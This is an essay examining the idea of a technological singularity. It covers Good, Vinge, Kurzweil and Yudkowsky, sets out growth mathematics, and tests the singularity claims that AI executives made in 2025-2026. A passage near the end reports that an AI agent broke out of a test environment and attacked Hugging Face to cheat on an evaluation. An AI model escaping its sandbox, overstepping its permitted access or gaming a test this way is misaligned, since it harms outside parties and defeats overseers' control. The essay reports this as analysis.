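# The Technological Singularity: What the Idea Claims and How It Compares with Wonder-Weapon Myths

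## What futurists mean by a technological singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology, usually machine intelligence, changes human life so deeply that past experience is no longer a guide to the future. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s, and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in 2005. For most of its history, the singularity was a subject for futurists, who try to forecast change over decades. In 2026, the heads of some leading AI companies began saying it was already under way, and other researchers replied that it had not started.

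Some writers use "singularity" to mean a limit to prediction, others runaway growth in machine intelligence, and others a steady acceleration of all technology. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the rest, and evidence for one can even count against another.

A few terms recur in all versions of the idea. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Many futurists expect recursive self-improvement to turn AGI into superintelligence, and the singularity to follow from that.

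### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no well-defined value. Kurzweil (2005) illustrates it with y = 1/x in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. As x shrinks towards zero, y grows without limit, and at x = 0 it is undefined.

Whether a growing quantity can behave like this depends on how its speed of growth relates to its size. Let x be the quantity, such as the stock of technology, t the time in years, x₀ the starting amount and k a constant. Exponential growth follows the rule dx/dt = kx, which means the amount added each year is a fixed share of what already exists. The solution is x = x₀e^(kt), which becomes enormous but is finite at every date and has a constant doubling time.

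Hyperbolic growth follows dx/dt = kx². The yearly percentage increase is proportional to x, so when x doubles, its percentage growth rate doubles too. Separating the variables and integrating gives 1/x₀ − 1/x = kt, which rearranges to x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t). The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(kx₀), so the formula gives infinity after a finite number of years.

Take x₀ = 1 and k = 0.05 a year. Both quantities then start out growing at 5% a year.

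| Years elapsed | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 19 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 2.70 | 200 |
| 20 | 2.72 | no finite value |

After 20 years, the exponential quantity has grown about 2.7-fold. The hyperbolic one doubles in the first ten years, again in the next five, again in the next two and a half, and so on. Those intervals add up to exactly 20 years, so it doubles an unlimited number of times before the date arrives. Its value is always 20 divided by the number of years left, which is the form of Kurzweil's 1/x, with x as the time remaining. The two curves stay close over the first decade (1.65 against 2 by its end), so they might be hard to tell apart using patchy historical data.

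Growth can be very steep without producing a singularity. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes technological change as "double" exponential, meaning that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. If the 5% rate in the example also rose by 5% a year, the quantity would reach about 5.6 after 20 years and nearly 600 after 40, but it would never become infinite at any later date. An exponent only slightly above 1 in the growth rule is enough to produce a singularity. With dx/dt = kx^1.1, the quantity becomes infinite after 200 years instead of 20.

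No physical quantity becomes infinite, so a formula that has fitted the past but reaches infinity at some date should stop fitting before then, because energy, materials or people run short or some new process takes over. A hyperbolic trend therefore gives a latest date for the present pattern to break, but it does not show whether the break leads to a levelling-off or to something stranger.

Futurists also draw on the physics of black holes, and their image has two parts that are easy to confuse. Physicists use "singularity" for the centre of a black hole, where the standard equations give infinite density and the known laws fail. Some distance out is the event horizon, a boundary that light cannot escape from within. An observer who stays outside cannot learn what happens inside, and a traveller who crosses the horizon cannot return. Most people who speak of a technological singularity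 have the horizon in mind more than the centre, meaning a limit on what can be seen more than a breakdown of known laws.

Kurzweil, the best-known advocate, wrote in 2005 that growth rates would remain finite but become so extreme that the changes would appear to rupture history, at least to biological humans without enhancement. In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he calls the word "singularity" a metaphor and points out that exponential growth does not imply infinity. He says he chose the word because it captures how poorly people at their present level of intelligence can comprehend such a shift. The objection that nothing grows to infinity is correct, but it does not apply to his forecast, which does not include a mathematical singularity.

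### The founding texts

The word "singularity" entered the discussion of human history through a memorial essay, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). In it, Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, a fellow mathematician and friend of 25 years who had helped found game theory and the theory of computing. They had discussed the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it brought to human life. Ulam wrote that this acceleration gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

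This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Ulam gives no date for the conversation, uses no quotation marks for the sentence and does not say who brought up the word. Later writers, including Kurzweil, have often printed the line as von Neumann's own. The sentence directly follows a different worry, von Neumann's fear that humanity might lose interest in abstract science, and neither mentions thinking machines.

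In complex analysis, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value, rather than simply growing toward infinity as 1/x does near zero. Ulam does not say whether either man intended the technical sense. But a page later he writes that von Neumann's great knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation", a method of extending a function beyond the region where it is known. That method cannot extend a function to a singularity. If the two men had this mathematics in mind, the earliest idea of a technological singularity was mainly about a limit to extrapolation.

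Von Neumann's published concern was technology in general. In "Can We Survive Technology?", which appeared in *Fortune* in 1955, he argued that the industrial revolution had depended on having room to spread over ever wider territory and ever larger political units, and that it had now used up this safety factor.

I. J. Good, a British statistician, supplied the part about machines in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he imagined the process in stages. He thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a human baby's latent intelligence would then be possible at many times the expense, and one with the baby Newton's for a small percentage more. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. At that stage science would develop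 at an "explosive" rate, which he defined in a note as far faster than had ever occurred in any science. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought the odds were against it. In that case, people would have to settle for machines that were merely "fantastically useful" for retrieving information.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) made the argument that nearly every later writer on the singularity repeats. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent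 machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The definition settles only the first step, that a machine better than every person at everything intellectual is also better at designing machines. The case for a runaway depends on how much better the next machine would be and how long it would take to build, which are questions of fact that the definition does not answer. Good did not use the word "singularity" in this passage. He did not need it, because his claim concerns a mechanism, and one could believe in the mechanism while thinking its consequences fairly predictable. He did acknowledge the difficulty of prediction in his abstract, where he wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

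Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist, applied the word "singularity" to this mechanism. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists a January 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". That piece compared the coming transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. He set out the idea more fully ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He predicted that within thirty years people would be able to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. To be more specific, he added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

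Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

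Of the routes to superhuman intelligence that Vinge described, only computers that reach it on their own are AI in the usual sense. He grouped much of the rest as "intelligence amplification" and thought it a much easier route than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. In 1993 he estimated that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. Most discussion today leaves out the routes other than AI, but his definition does not depend on which one succeeds.

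The singularity depends on minds greater than human. Without them, Vinge wrote, even continued technical progress would produce only a glut of riches that society never properly absorbed. In the scenario he described, hardware stops improving because nobody can automate the design work, computers are powerful but never wake up, and people enjoy a golden age that is also the end of progress. By this standard, a technology could transform the economy without bringing about a singularity.

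Vinge argued for such a break by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection can test the results on living bodies. Humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run "what if" experiments in their heads. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would be about as far ahead of people as people are of other animals. At that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He observed that science-fiction writers had felt this first. Those who tried to extrapolate technology carefully kept running into an "opaque wall" across the future, and the wall was getting closer. In a remark that Elon University collected, he said he chose the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

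Vinge called a mind equal to a human one but much faster "weakly superhuman." A strongly superhuman mind would differ from a human one in kind, not only in speed. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's experience, would ever arrive at a human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence dealt with the weak sort, but that the strong sort was the better guide to what a singularity would bring.

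Kurzweil emphasizes accelerating technological change more than the arrival of a new kind of mind. He defined the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that human life will be "irreversibly transformed". He bases this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns: each stage of an evolutionary process, technology included, supplies the tools for the next, so progress speeds up. He holds that the rate of fundamental technical innovation doubles every decade, and from this he calculated that the twenty-first century would see around 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. If each of ten decades runs at twice the rate of the one before, beginning at double the rate of 2000, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. (If the rate rises smoothly instead of in steps, the total is nearer 15,000.) Whether innovation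 can be measured in "years of progress" at all is a question for the historical argument. As part of the definition, the figure shows how much change ordinary exponential growth can produce without ever becoming infinite.

An exponential curve, however, has no special bend that could fix a date for the singularity. Kurzweil writes of the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive, but the knee appears in a different place when the curve is redrawn on a different scale. His date of about 2045, which he repeated in 2024, must therefore come from a threshold that he chose himself. In the later book the threshold is the merging of people with AI, when tiny machines connect human brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud and multiply their computing power millions of times. Kurzweil considers the merged civilisation still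 human and the next step in a development that began with the first cells, whereas Vinge thinks the human era ends at the singularity.

### Three meanings and their conflicts

By the mid-2000s, people were using the word "singularity" for all of these ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, distinguished three schools of thought in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a research group he had founded. He gave each school a modest "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim".

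*Accelerating change* is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up because new technology helps produce more technology, so people are wrong to expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lives. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

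Vinge's *event horizon* school makes the core claim that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will become different in kind and far weirder than most science fiction. The strong form of the thesis holds that nobody can know what a superhuman intelligence would do without being at least as intelligent, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. A person would have to play at Deep Blue's level to know where it would move.

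Good and Yudkowsky himself belong to the *intelligence explosion* school. Its core claim is that because intelligence is the source of technology, technology that improves intelligence creates a self-reinforcing loop. The strong claim is that, as in a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process quickly reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it.

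The comparison with a chain reaction makes the strong claim precise. Suppose each improvement leads to r others. If r is 0.9, a single improvement starts a series that dies away after a total of ten, counting the original. If r is 1.1, the series never dies away, and its fiftieth generation alone contains more than a hundred improvements. A small difference in r therefore separates a useful boost from a runaway. The timetable also depends on how long each generation takes, which might be a week or a decade. If each took half as long as the one before, the whole unlimited series would fit into a finite time, as the doublings do in hyperbolic growth.

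More recent writers have divided the intelligence explosion according to which parts of the loop machines take over. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a software explosion, in which AI improving software is enough by itself for rapid and accelerating progress; an AI-technology explosion, which also requires AI to improve chip design; and a full-stack explosion, which requires AI to improve chip production as well. A software explosion could move fastest, because training a new model takes far less time than building a chip factory.

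Yudkowsky's main complaint was that people mixed the schools together. Their strong claims conflict, although their core claims support one another. Vinge, for instance, used the steady improvement of computer hardware to estimate when superhuman intelligence would arrive, which is an argument from accelerating change, and he quoted Good at length on the runaway that would follow.

The clash is plainest over prediction. Vinge and Kurzweil both offered dates, but Vinge predicted only when we would reach the horizon, between 2005 and 2030, which he could do without contradicting himself. Kurzweil dated events beyond it. He expected computers to pass for human in conversation by the end of the 2020s, the Singularity some fifteen years later, and machine intelligence trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence by 2100. If the strong event-horizon claim holds,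 nobody in 2005 could have had grounds for a statement about 2100. Kurzweil found it "difficult, although not impossible" to look beyond the horizon, and argued that people have enough power of abstraction to say meaningful things about what lies there. He also expected people who merged with machines to grow intelligent enough to keep understanding events, so that the horizon would exist only for those who remained unenhanced.

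Kurzweil is more convincing here, at least against the absolute claim that nothing can be predicted beyond the singularity. A weak chess player cannot foresee Deep Blue's moves but can predict with some confidence that it will win. Similarly, one might predict that a superintelligence would obey the laws of physics, or that it would achieve its aims, without knowing how. Vinge himself discussed what might follow the singularity, including human extinction, immortality and the treatment of people who remained unaltered, and he offered strong superhumanity as a basis for the best available guesses. A more moderate claim, that detailed forecasts fail but some broad ones may hold, is still defensible. That is a serious limit, and it makes Kurzweil's exact dates and multiples look much less secure than the general direction he predicts.

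Smooth acceleration is also hard to reconcile with an intelligence explosion. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay, Yudkowsky objected to extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and out to 2099. Human engineers, thinking at human speed, produced the historical trend, so progress should outpace that trend once minds running at the speed of transistors do the engineering. Kurzweil, by contrast, considers the objection that technological change will eventually become too fast for humans to manage, and answers that the shift to nonbiological intelligence will allow the trend to continue. For Kurzweil to be right, machine researchers would have to speed up progress by about the amount needed to stay on the existing trend, and it is hard to see why they would.

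The meanings also differ in what could refute them. A slowdown in computing or innovation would count against accelerating change, and anyone can look for one in existing data. The case for an intelligence explosion depends on how strongly AI research feeds back into itself, which can be observed only once AI systems do a large share of the research. A limit to prediction is harder to test in advance, because a failed forecast may only reflect a poor forecaster. Yudkowsky held that a definition should come with premises and a conclusion. He rejected an older definition, the time when technological development is fastest, arguing that nothing followed from it.

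### What people meant in 2026

Nearly two decades later, people were still conflating the meanings. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk had been making the same argument since January, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). News reports of Altman's remark explained the word in different ways. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) defined it as the threshold at which AI surpasses humans. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (Zahn, 2026) described it as a technology that can improve itself. The Jerusalem Post's *Has the AI Singularity Already Arrived?* (2026) called it the moment when AI becomes better than humans at generating results.

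Different evidence bears on each of these meanings. Yaniv Romano, a professor at the Technion in Haifa, told The Jerusalem Post that the singularity might have been reached, and cited studies in which AI models solved mathematical problems that humans cannot. Such proofs are directly relevant if the word means better results than humans produce, but they are at most an indirect sign of self-improvement. In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), academics took self-improvement as the test and answered no, because AI could not yet learn as it went along or make itself smarter. Axios reported the following week that Anthropic was describing its Claude models as already helping to build more powerful AI and as possibly close to automating nearly all AI research and engineering. The two positions are less opposed than they sound, because a model that helps engineers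 build its successor is part of a loop like the one Good described, even if it cannot alter itself and people still do some of the work.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers to speak of "the AI exponential". Taken literally, that is a different forecast, because exponential growth doesn't change character at any particular date. Altman's view is closer to Amodei's term than his own choice of word suggests. In the same interview, he described the transition as part of one continuing exponential, with no single tipping point.

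## What it would take to rewrite the conditions of human life

A change without a tipping point, of the kind Altman described, is hard to recognise while it is happening. Many inventions have also changed human life deeply without making past experience useless. Four criteria help to sort them:

- breadth, or how many parts of life change, such as work, food, health, family, war and government
- permanence, or whether people could return to the old way of living if they wished
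- speed, or how long the change takes compared with a lifetime of about 80 years
- control, or whether human beings still make the decisions that steer society afterwards

The speed of a change matters because people learn how to live mostly when they are young. If a change takes ten generations, parents can prepare their children for roughly the world they will live in. A change that takes ten years forces mid-career workers to start again, along with the schools, courts and ministries built for the old conditions.

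### Five earlier technologies

| Technology | Breadth | Permanence | Speed | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Nearly all of life | Permanent at today's population | Thousands of years | Human |
| Printing | Religion, learning, government | Permanent where people adopted it | Decades for presses, centuries for mass literacy | Human |
| Electricity | Most of life | Reversible only at enormous cost | About one lifetime | Human |
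| Antibiotics | Mainly medicine | Can lapse through resistance | About a decade | Human |
| Nuclear weapons | War and diplomacy | Weapons reversible, knowledge not | Under seven years | Human, but very few people |

Farming is the deepest and slowest change on the list. Before it began, more than 10,000 years ago, the world probably held a few million people. Over 8 billion now depend on it, so a return to hunting and gathering would kill nearly everyone. Farming took roughly 2,500 years to spread across Europe from Greece to Britain, and most people alive during those centuries would have seen little change in their lifetimes.

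Printing spread faster, but unevenly. By 1500, about half a century after Gutenberg's first books, printers worked in more than 200 European towns, though most Europeans still could not read. The Ottoman Empire had no officially approved press for Turkish books until the 1720s, so a large society could do without the technology for centuries.

Electricity comes closest to being both broad and fast. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. About half of American homes had electricity by the mid-1920s and nearly all by the mid-1950s, so a person who grew up by lamplight could have a refrigerator and a television in old age. Factories could have benefited sooner than they did, but many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The bigger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged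 the building.

Antibiotics and nuclear weapons are hard to classify. Within about a decade of the first mass production of penicillin in the 1940s, doctors could routinely cure infections that had often been fatal, but this gain can disappear without anyone choosing to give it up, because bacteria evolve resistance. Nuclear weapons let a handful of leaders destroy much of civilisation in an afternoon, but a simple count of the parts of life affected misses this important change, because the weapons altered few daily activities. A country can also give them up, as South Africa did when it dismantled the six it had built.

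People still made the decisions after all five technologies arrived. Farming and electricity changed what people could decide about, and nuclear weapons left one terrible decision to a few people, but no earlier invention had aims or judgement of its own.

### Transformation, singularity and catastrophe

A transformative technology must change many parts of human life permanently. Farming qualifies even though the change took millennia, and electricity arguably does too. A singularity in Vinge's sense must also happen quickly and end human control, because he expected the human era to end within a short time. Kurzweil's version is harder to classify, because humans stay in control only if people who have merged with machines still count as human.

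An existential risk is a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The term describes how bad the outcome would be, whatever the cause, so an asteroid could qualify. A singularity could in principle turn out well, if machines far cleverer than people governed kindly. Some would still call that a catastrophe, because humanity would have permanently lost the power to govern itself. Evidence about computers can't settle that disagreement, because it is about values.

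Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, separate these questions for a similar reason. They argue that whether AGI will transform society comes logically before whether the transformation will help or harm, but that public debate often skips the first question. They cite a 2023 statement in which prominent AI researchers warned of extinction. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, presented it as the warning of "scientists and experts", although experts were divided on whether AGI would change society that much.

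### The technologies proponents name

Superhuman AI could meet all four criteria. Thinking goes into nearly everything people do, so AI could have broader uses than electricity, and it might also supply the other technologies futurists hope for. Altman made this case on a podcast in December 2026, according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026). He suggested that upcoming models, given enough computing power and some kind of feedback loop, might produce nanobots or a space elevator, and that the common cold would disappear. Ending the common cold would be a narrow improvement, but a machine that could do everything on his list would have much broader effects.

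People would not necessarily lose control to machines more intelligent than they are. If they did, machines might take power against people's wishes, or people might hand it over. People might also keep the formal right to approve decisions whose reasons they can no longer follow. They would then be legally in charge, but it would be less clear whether they were in charge in practice.

Brain emulation means scanning a brain in enough detail that a computer model of it behaves as the person would. If it worked, the social effects could be almost as broad as those of superhuman AI, because an owner could copy a skilled worker's emulation like any other file. A copy running at a thousand times normal speed would live through a year in under nine hours. Whether humans would still be in control depends on whether emulated people count as human. Current technology falls far short of emulating a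 human brain. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has some 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram alone does not show how the connections change as the brain learns.

Enhancing human minds directly, through drugs, genetics or brain implants, is the candidate most likely to keep people in charge, at least those who receive it. Genetic methods would be slow, since an embryo chosen or edited today needs about twenty years to become an adult, but implants could spread faster. According to Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, Musk and Altman have both said that humans will eventually need to merge with computers, and see this as the only hope of controlling superintelligent machines. But Fisher and Severini, drawing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, point out that transistors are tens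 of millions of times faster than neurons. The biological part of a merged mind would slow the machine part down if it had to approve every step, and the human share of the decisions would shrink if it didn't.

Molecular nanotechnology, which the engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized in the 1980s, would build products by placing molecules exactly where a design calls for them. It could transform manufacturing, medicine and weapons, but it is a tool, so people would still decide what to make. Its feasibility is in dispute. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that mechanical "fingers" made of atoms would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms reliably. Drexler replied that his designs needed no such fingers, and that living cells already build precise structures without them.

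Greatly extended lifespans would change marriage, careers, inheritance and politics, but could not do so quickly. Even if a treatment stopped ageing entirely tomorrow, an 80-year-old would need another 70 years to reach 150. A change that takes a century, which seems slow today, would seem fast to people who lived for a thousand years.

Nanotechnology and longer lives would transform human life, but they would not be a singularity in Vinge's sense. Of the candidates, only superhuman AI plainly threatens human control, and it is the only one that industry leaders described as close in 2026.

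### Whether people set the pace

Even a technology with enormous potential will not change most lives until companies, hospitals and governments adopt it. This is central to Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. Kapoor and Narayanan had made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which counted electricity and the internet among "normal" technologies.

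The "missing quadrant" comes from a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential against how seriously they take the obstacles between a capability and its effects. Kapoor and colleagues use "technological determinism" for the view that superintelligence will overcome the obstacles. They attribute it to many AI chief executives and, more surprisingly, to some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing down the models. The opposite corner holds people who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves in the smaller group that takes both potential and obstacles seriously.

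Medicine is their main example. Determinists expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases rapidly. Their opponents reply that clinical trials, which take years, are the real bottleneck. Some arithmetic shows how strong that reply is. Suppose a new drug takes twelve years, four for discovery and eight for trials and approval. If AI makes discovery a hundred times faster, that stage shrinks to about two weeks, but the total only falls to just over eight years. Making discovery a million times faster would save barely two weeks more. In general, if a share p of the time speeds up by a factor s, the whole process speeds up by

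1/((1 − p) + p/s),

which can never exceed 1/(1 − p). In the example p is one third, so the limit is 1.5.

Kapoor and colleagues think the analysis should begin here, with the question of how to shorten the other eight years, perhaps by testing drugs in computer simulations or redesigning the approval process. They also think society should sometimes want to remove the obstacles, and they criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

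Reports from inside companies fit their account well. Executives told Emily Peck of Axios that most firms have yet to work out what to do with the AI tools they are spending billions on (*AI's anti-change agents*, Peck, 2026). Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, reports in *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) that at almost every company that has adopted AI aggressively, a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive in a year. This has led to infighting and confusion about how to coordinate, with no company-wide boom. Those multiples come from conversations with executives, so they are impressions more than measurements, but the pattern resembles that of the factory owners who bought an electric motor and kept the belts.

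New companies, however, have no old ways of working to preserve. Kahn reports that new sign-ups to the payments firm Stripe rose 50% in a year, its biggest jump ever, and that the median business among its 2026 customers was earning 50% more than the 2025 group had at the same stage. Some of that could be Stripe gaining market share. But a Nasdaq analysis of US Census data also shows growth, with one-person firms up 20% since 2025 and the formation of larger ones roughly flat. If organisations slow AI down mainly because they are old, new ones could replace them faster than they reform.

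The harder challenge concerns what happens if AI surpasses people generally. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the earlier essay, argues that the essay underrates the changes superintelligent AI may bring. It also suggests that the essay is popular because people want it to be true, which may be so but isn't evidence about AI. The stronger argument is that the limit of 1/(1 − p) holds only while the human share of the work stays fixed. Regulators, managers and customers can set the pace as long as they make the decisions. But a company run entirely by AI would have no staff to retrain or office politics to manage, and a government that let AI approve drugs would not wait for a committee. The view of Kapoor and colleagues is therefore most convincing if people stay in control, and least convincing in the case Vinge had in mind. Physical limits would remain in both cases, since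 measuring a drug's effects over five years takes five years even if AI runs the trial.

### Rival readings of technological history

People who agree on what today's AI can do still disagree about how much it will change. Fisher and Severini trace this to different beliefs about how technology has developed in the past. They call those who expect AGI to alter society profoundly "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics", and divide each group into strong and weak forms. Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, think the change is inevitable. Bostrom, a weak transformationalist, thinks it is likely if present trends in technology continue and superintelligence is possible. Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts but expect technology to follow a different curve. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that such forecasts mean much.

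Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data Kurzweil used, believes that growth under competition follows an S-curve, rising steeply and then leveling off at a ceiling. Kurzweil accepts this for any single technology, but thinks each one gives way to a successor with a steeper curve, so the total keeps growing exponentially. In the simplest S-curve, a quantity x with a ceiling K has a relative growth rate of k(1 − x/K), where k is the constant rate of the matching exponential. When x is 1% of K, its growth rate is only 1% below k, a difference too small for any historical record to show. Both men could therefore fit their curves to the same data and still disagree about whether growth will level off.

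Forecasts that growth will level off can be as wrong as optimistic ones. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and estimated that it would settle at about 72% of people. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at around 92% and still rising. Modis had offered his number as notional, but the gap shows how much such forecasts depend on a ceiling that nobody can observe in advance.

Fisher and Severini conclude that the dispute depends on three questions that science cannot settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovation will keep growing exponentially. They are right that expertise in building AI does not answer these questions, but the one about biology now matters less than they suggest. Mollick reports that a mathematician working with an Anthropic model proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.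 The proof is valid whether or not the model "really" understands it, and AI could likewise change society without understanding what it does.

A narrower version of the dispute can now be tested. The economist Daron Acemoglu, one of the skeptics whom Fisher and Severini discuss, argued in 2024 that AI will learn by copying people at tasks where success is hard to measure, and so will not surpass them there. Mathematical proofs do not refute this argument, because anyone with the training can check a proof. Kapoor and colleagues see a similar gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones, and have begun to measure it. In their first tests, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. If later agents pass such tests, one of the best arguments for slow change will be considerably weaker.

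### Testing the announcements of 2025 and 2026

Altman has described where we stand relative to the singularity in three different ways. In June 2025, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", and added that life was so far much less weird than it seemed it should be. In July 2026, he said that we were in the singularity. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on December 6 he agreed with people in San Francisco that "we are on the eve of the singularity". We cannot be on the eve of something that has already begun, so either the meaning of "singularity" changed between these statements or at least one of them is wrong.

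As a claim about prediction, "on the eve" is the most plausible of the three. Sanders reports that Altman felt unable to make a confident prediction about 2029, which puts the limit of his foresight a few years ahead. He also wanted governments to limit how far AI may surpass human intelligence, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". In effect, he was forecasting a singularity and asking governments to stop it short of Vinge's version.

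Forecasting records could refute the claim that people have passed the horizon. If forecasters predict jobs, prices and laws two years ahead about as well in 2028 as they did in 2020, people can still foresee the near future. Mathematics offers a first hint that forecasts may be failing. Mollick writes that, shortly before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, bettors expected a proof in 2035, and one leading mathematician thought it unlikely before 2050. Those forecasts were far off, but only about the date of an event that bettors did expect, and in a single field.

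The July statement is weaker as a claim about an intelligence explosion. Axios observed in August that humans still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. In December, Altman himself described pushing "the button on full RSI", or recursive self-improvement, as a decision still to come. "In the singularity" is defensible in this sense only if it includes the early stage, when people and AI improve AI together. Fortune (2025) had interpreted even the previous year's phrase, "event horizon", as the point where AI begins to improve itself. The claim that an explosion is imminent would be clearly refuted if laboratories handed most of their research to AI and found that, with the same computing power, each new model brought smaller gains or took longer to build.

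Accelerating change is the easiest meaning of "singularity" to satisfy, since an exponential trend is always under way. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a more specific claim of this kind when he told an International Monetary Fund meeting in October that the singularity had begun, in a lecture he published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). Kahn writes that Clark meant AI was speeding up science beyond the pace people can keep up with. That already describes part of mathematics. In October, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated papers on more than 370 open problems, and mathematicians expected to need months or even years to work through them. If they clear the backlog and nothing like it appears in sciences that depend on slow experiments, Clark's claim will seem to describe only one unusual discipline.

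Musk's statements are harder to test because he offers such varied evidence. Kahn quotes him as saying in January 2026 that "we have entered the singularity". By early February he was calling a social network where AI agents talk to one another its beginning, as Ma (2026) reported in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*. Conversation between machines would support an intelligence explosion only if it made the machines better at building AI. Over the summer he gave a different reason, which Axios quoted in August: "AI is already superhuman at many things." That is true, but pocket calculators were superhuman at arithmetic, and Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine required superiority in every intellectual activity. Musk's claim could hold if "singularity" means accelerating change, in which case a return to the slower technical progress of earlier decades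 would count against it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, complained that none of the executives had defined "singularity". In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* (Marcus), he went through several definitions and found that none had been met. People had not merged with computers, an age of abundance had not arrived, and AI could do at most two of the ten expert-level tasks he had listed for a bet. He wrote before the autumn's mathematical results, which may have raised that count. Those results do not change the fact that people have not merged with computers, and Kurzweil's own threshold is that merger.

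The executives' claims are weakest on control. In July, an agent using two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The agent was pursuing a task that people had given it, and OpenAI was able to shut it down. Marcus argued that people could still switch AI off and that greed was the main reason they did not. He may have conceded more than he intended, since a technology that people could stop but never would is close to permanent. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said in The Star's *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here* (2026) that it was difficult to know whether the boundary had been crossed, and that this uncertainty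 left governments little time to prevent a race to superintelligence.

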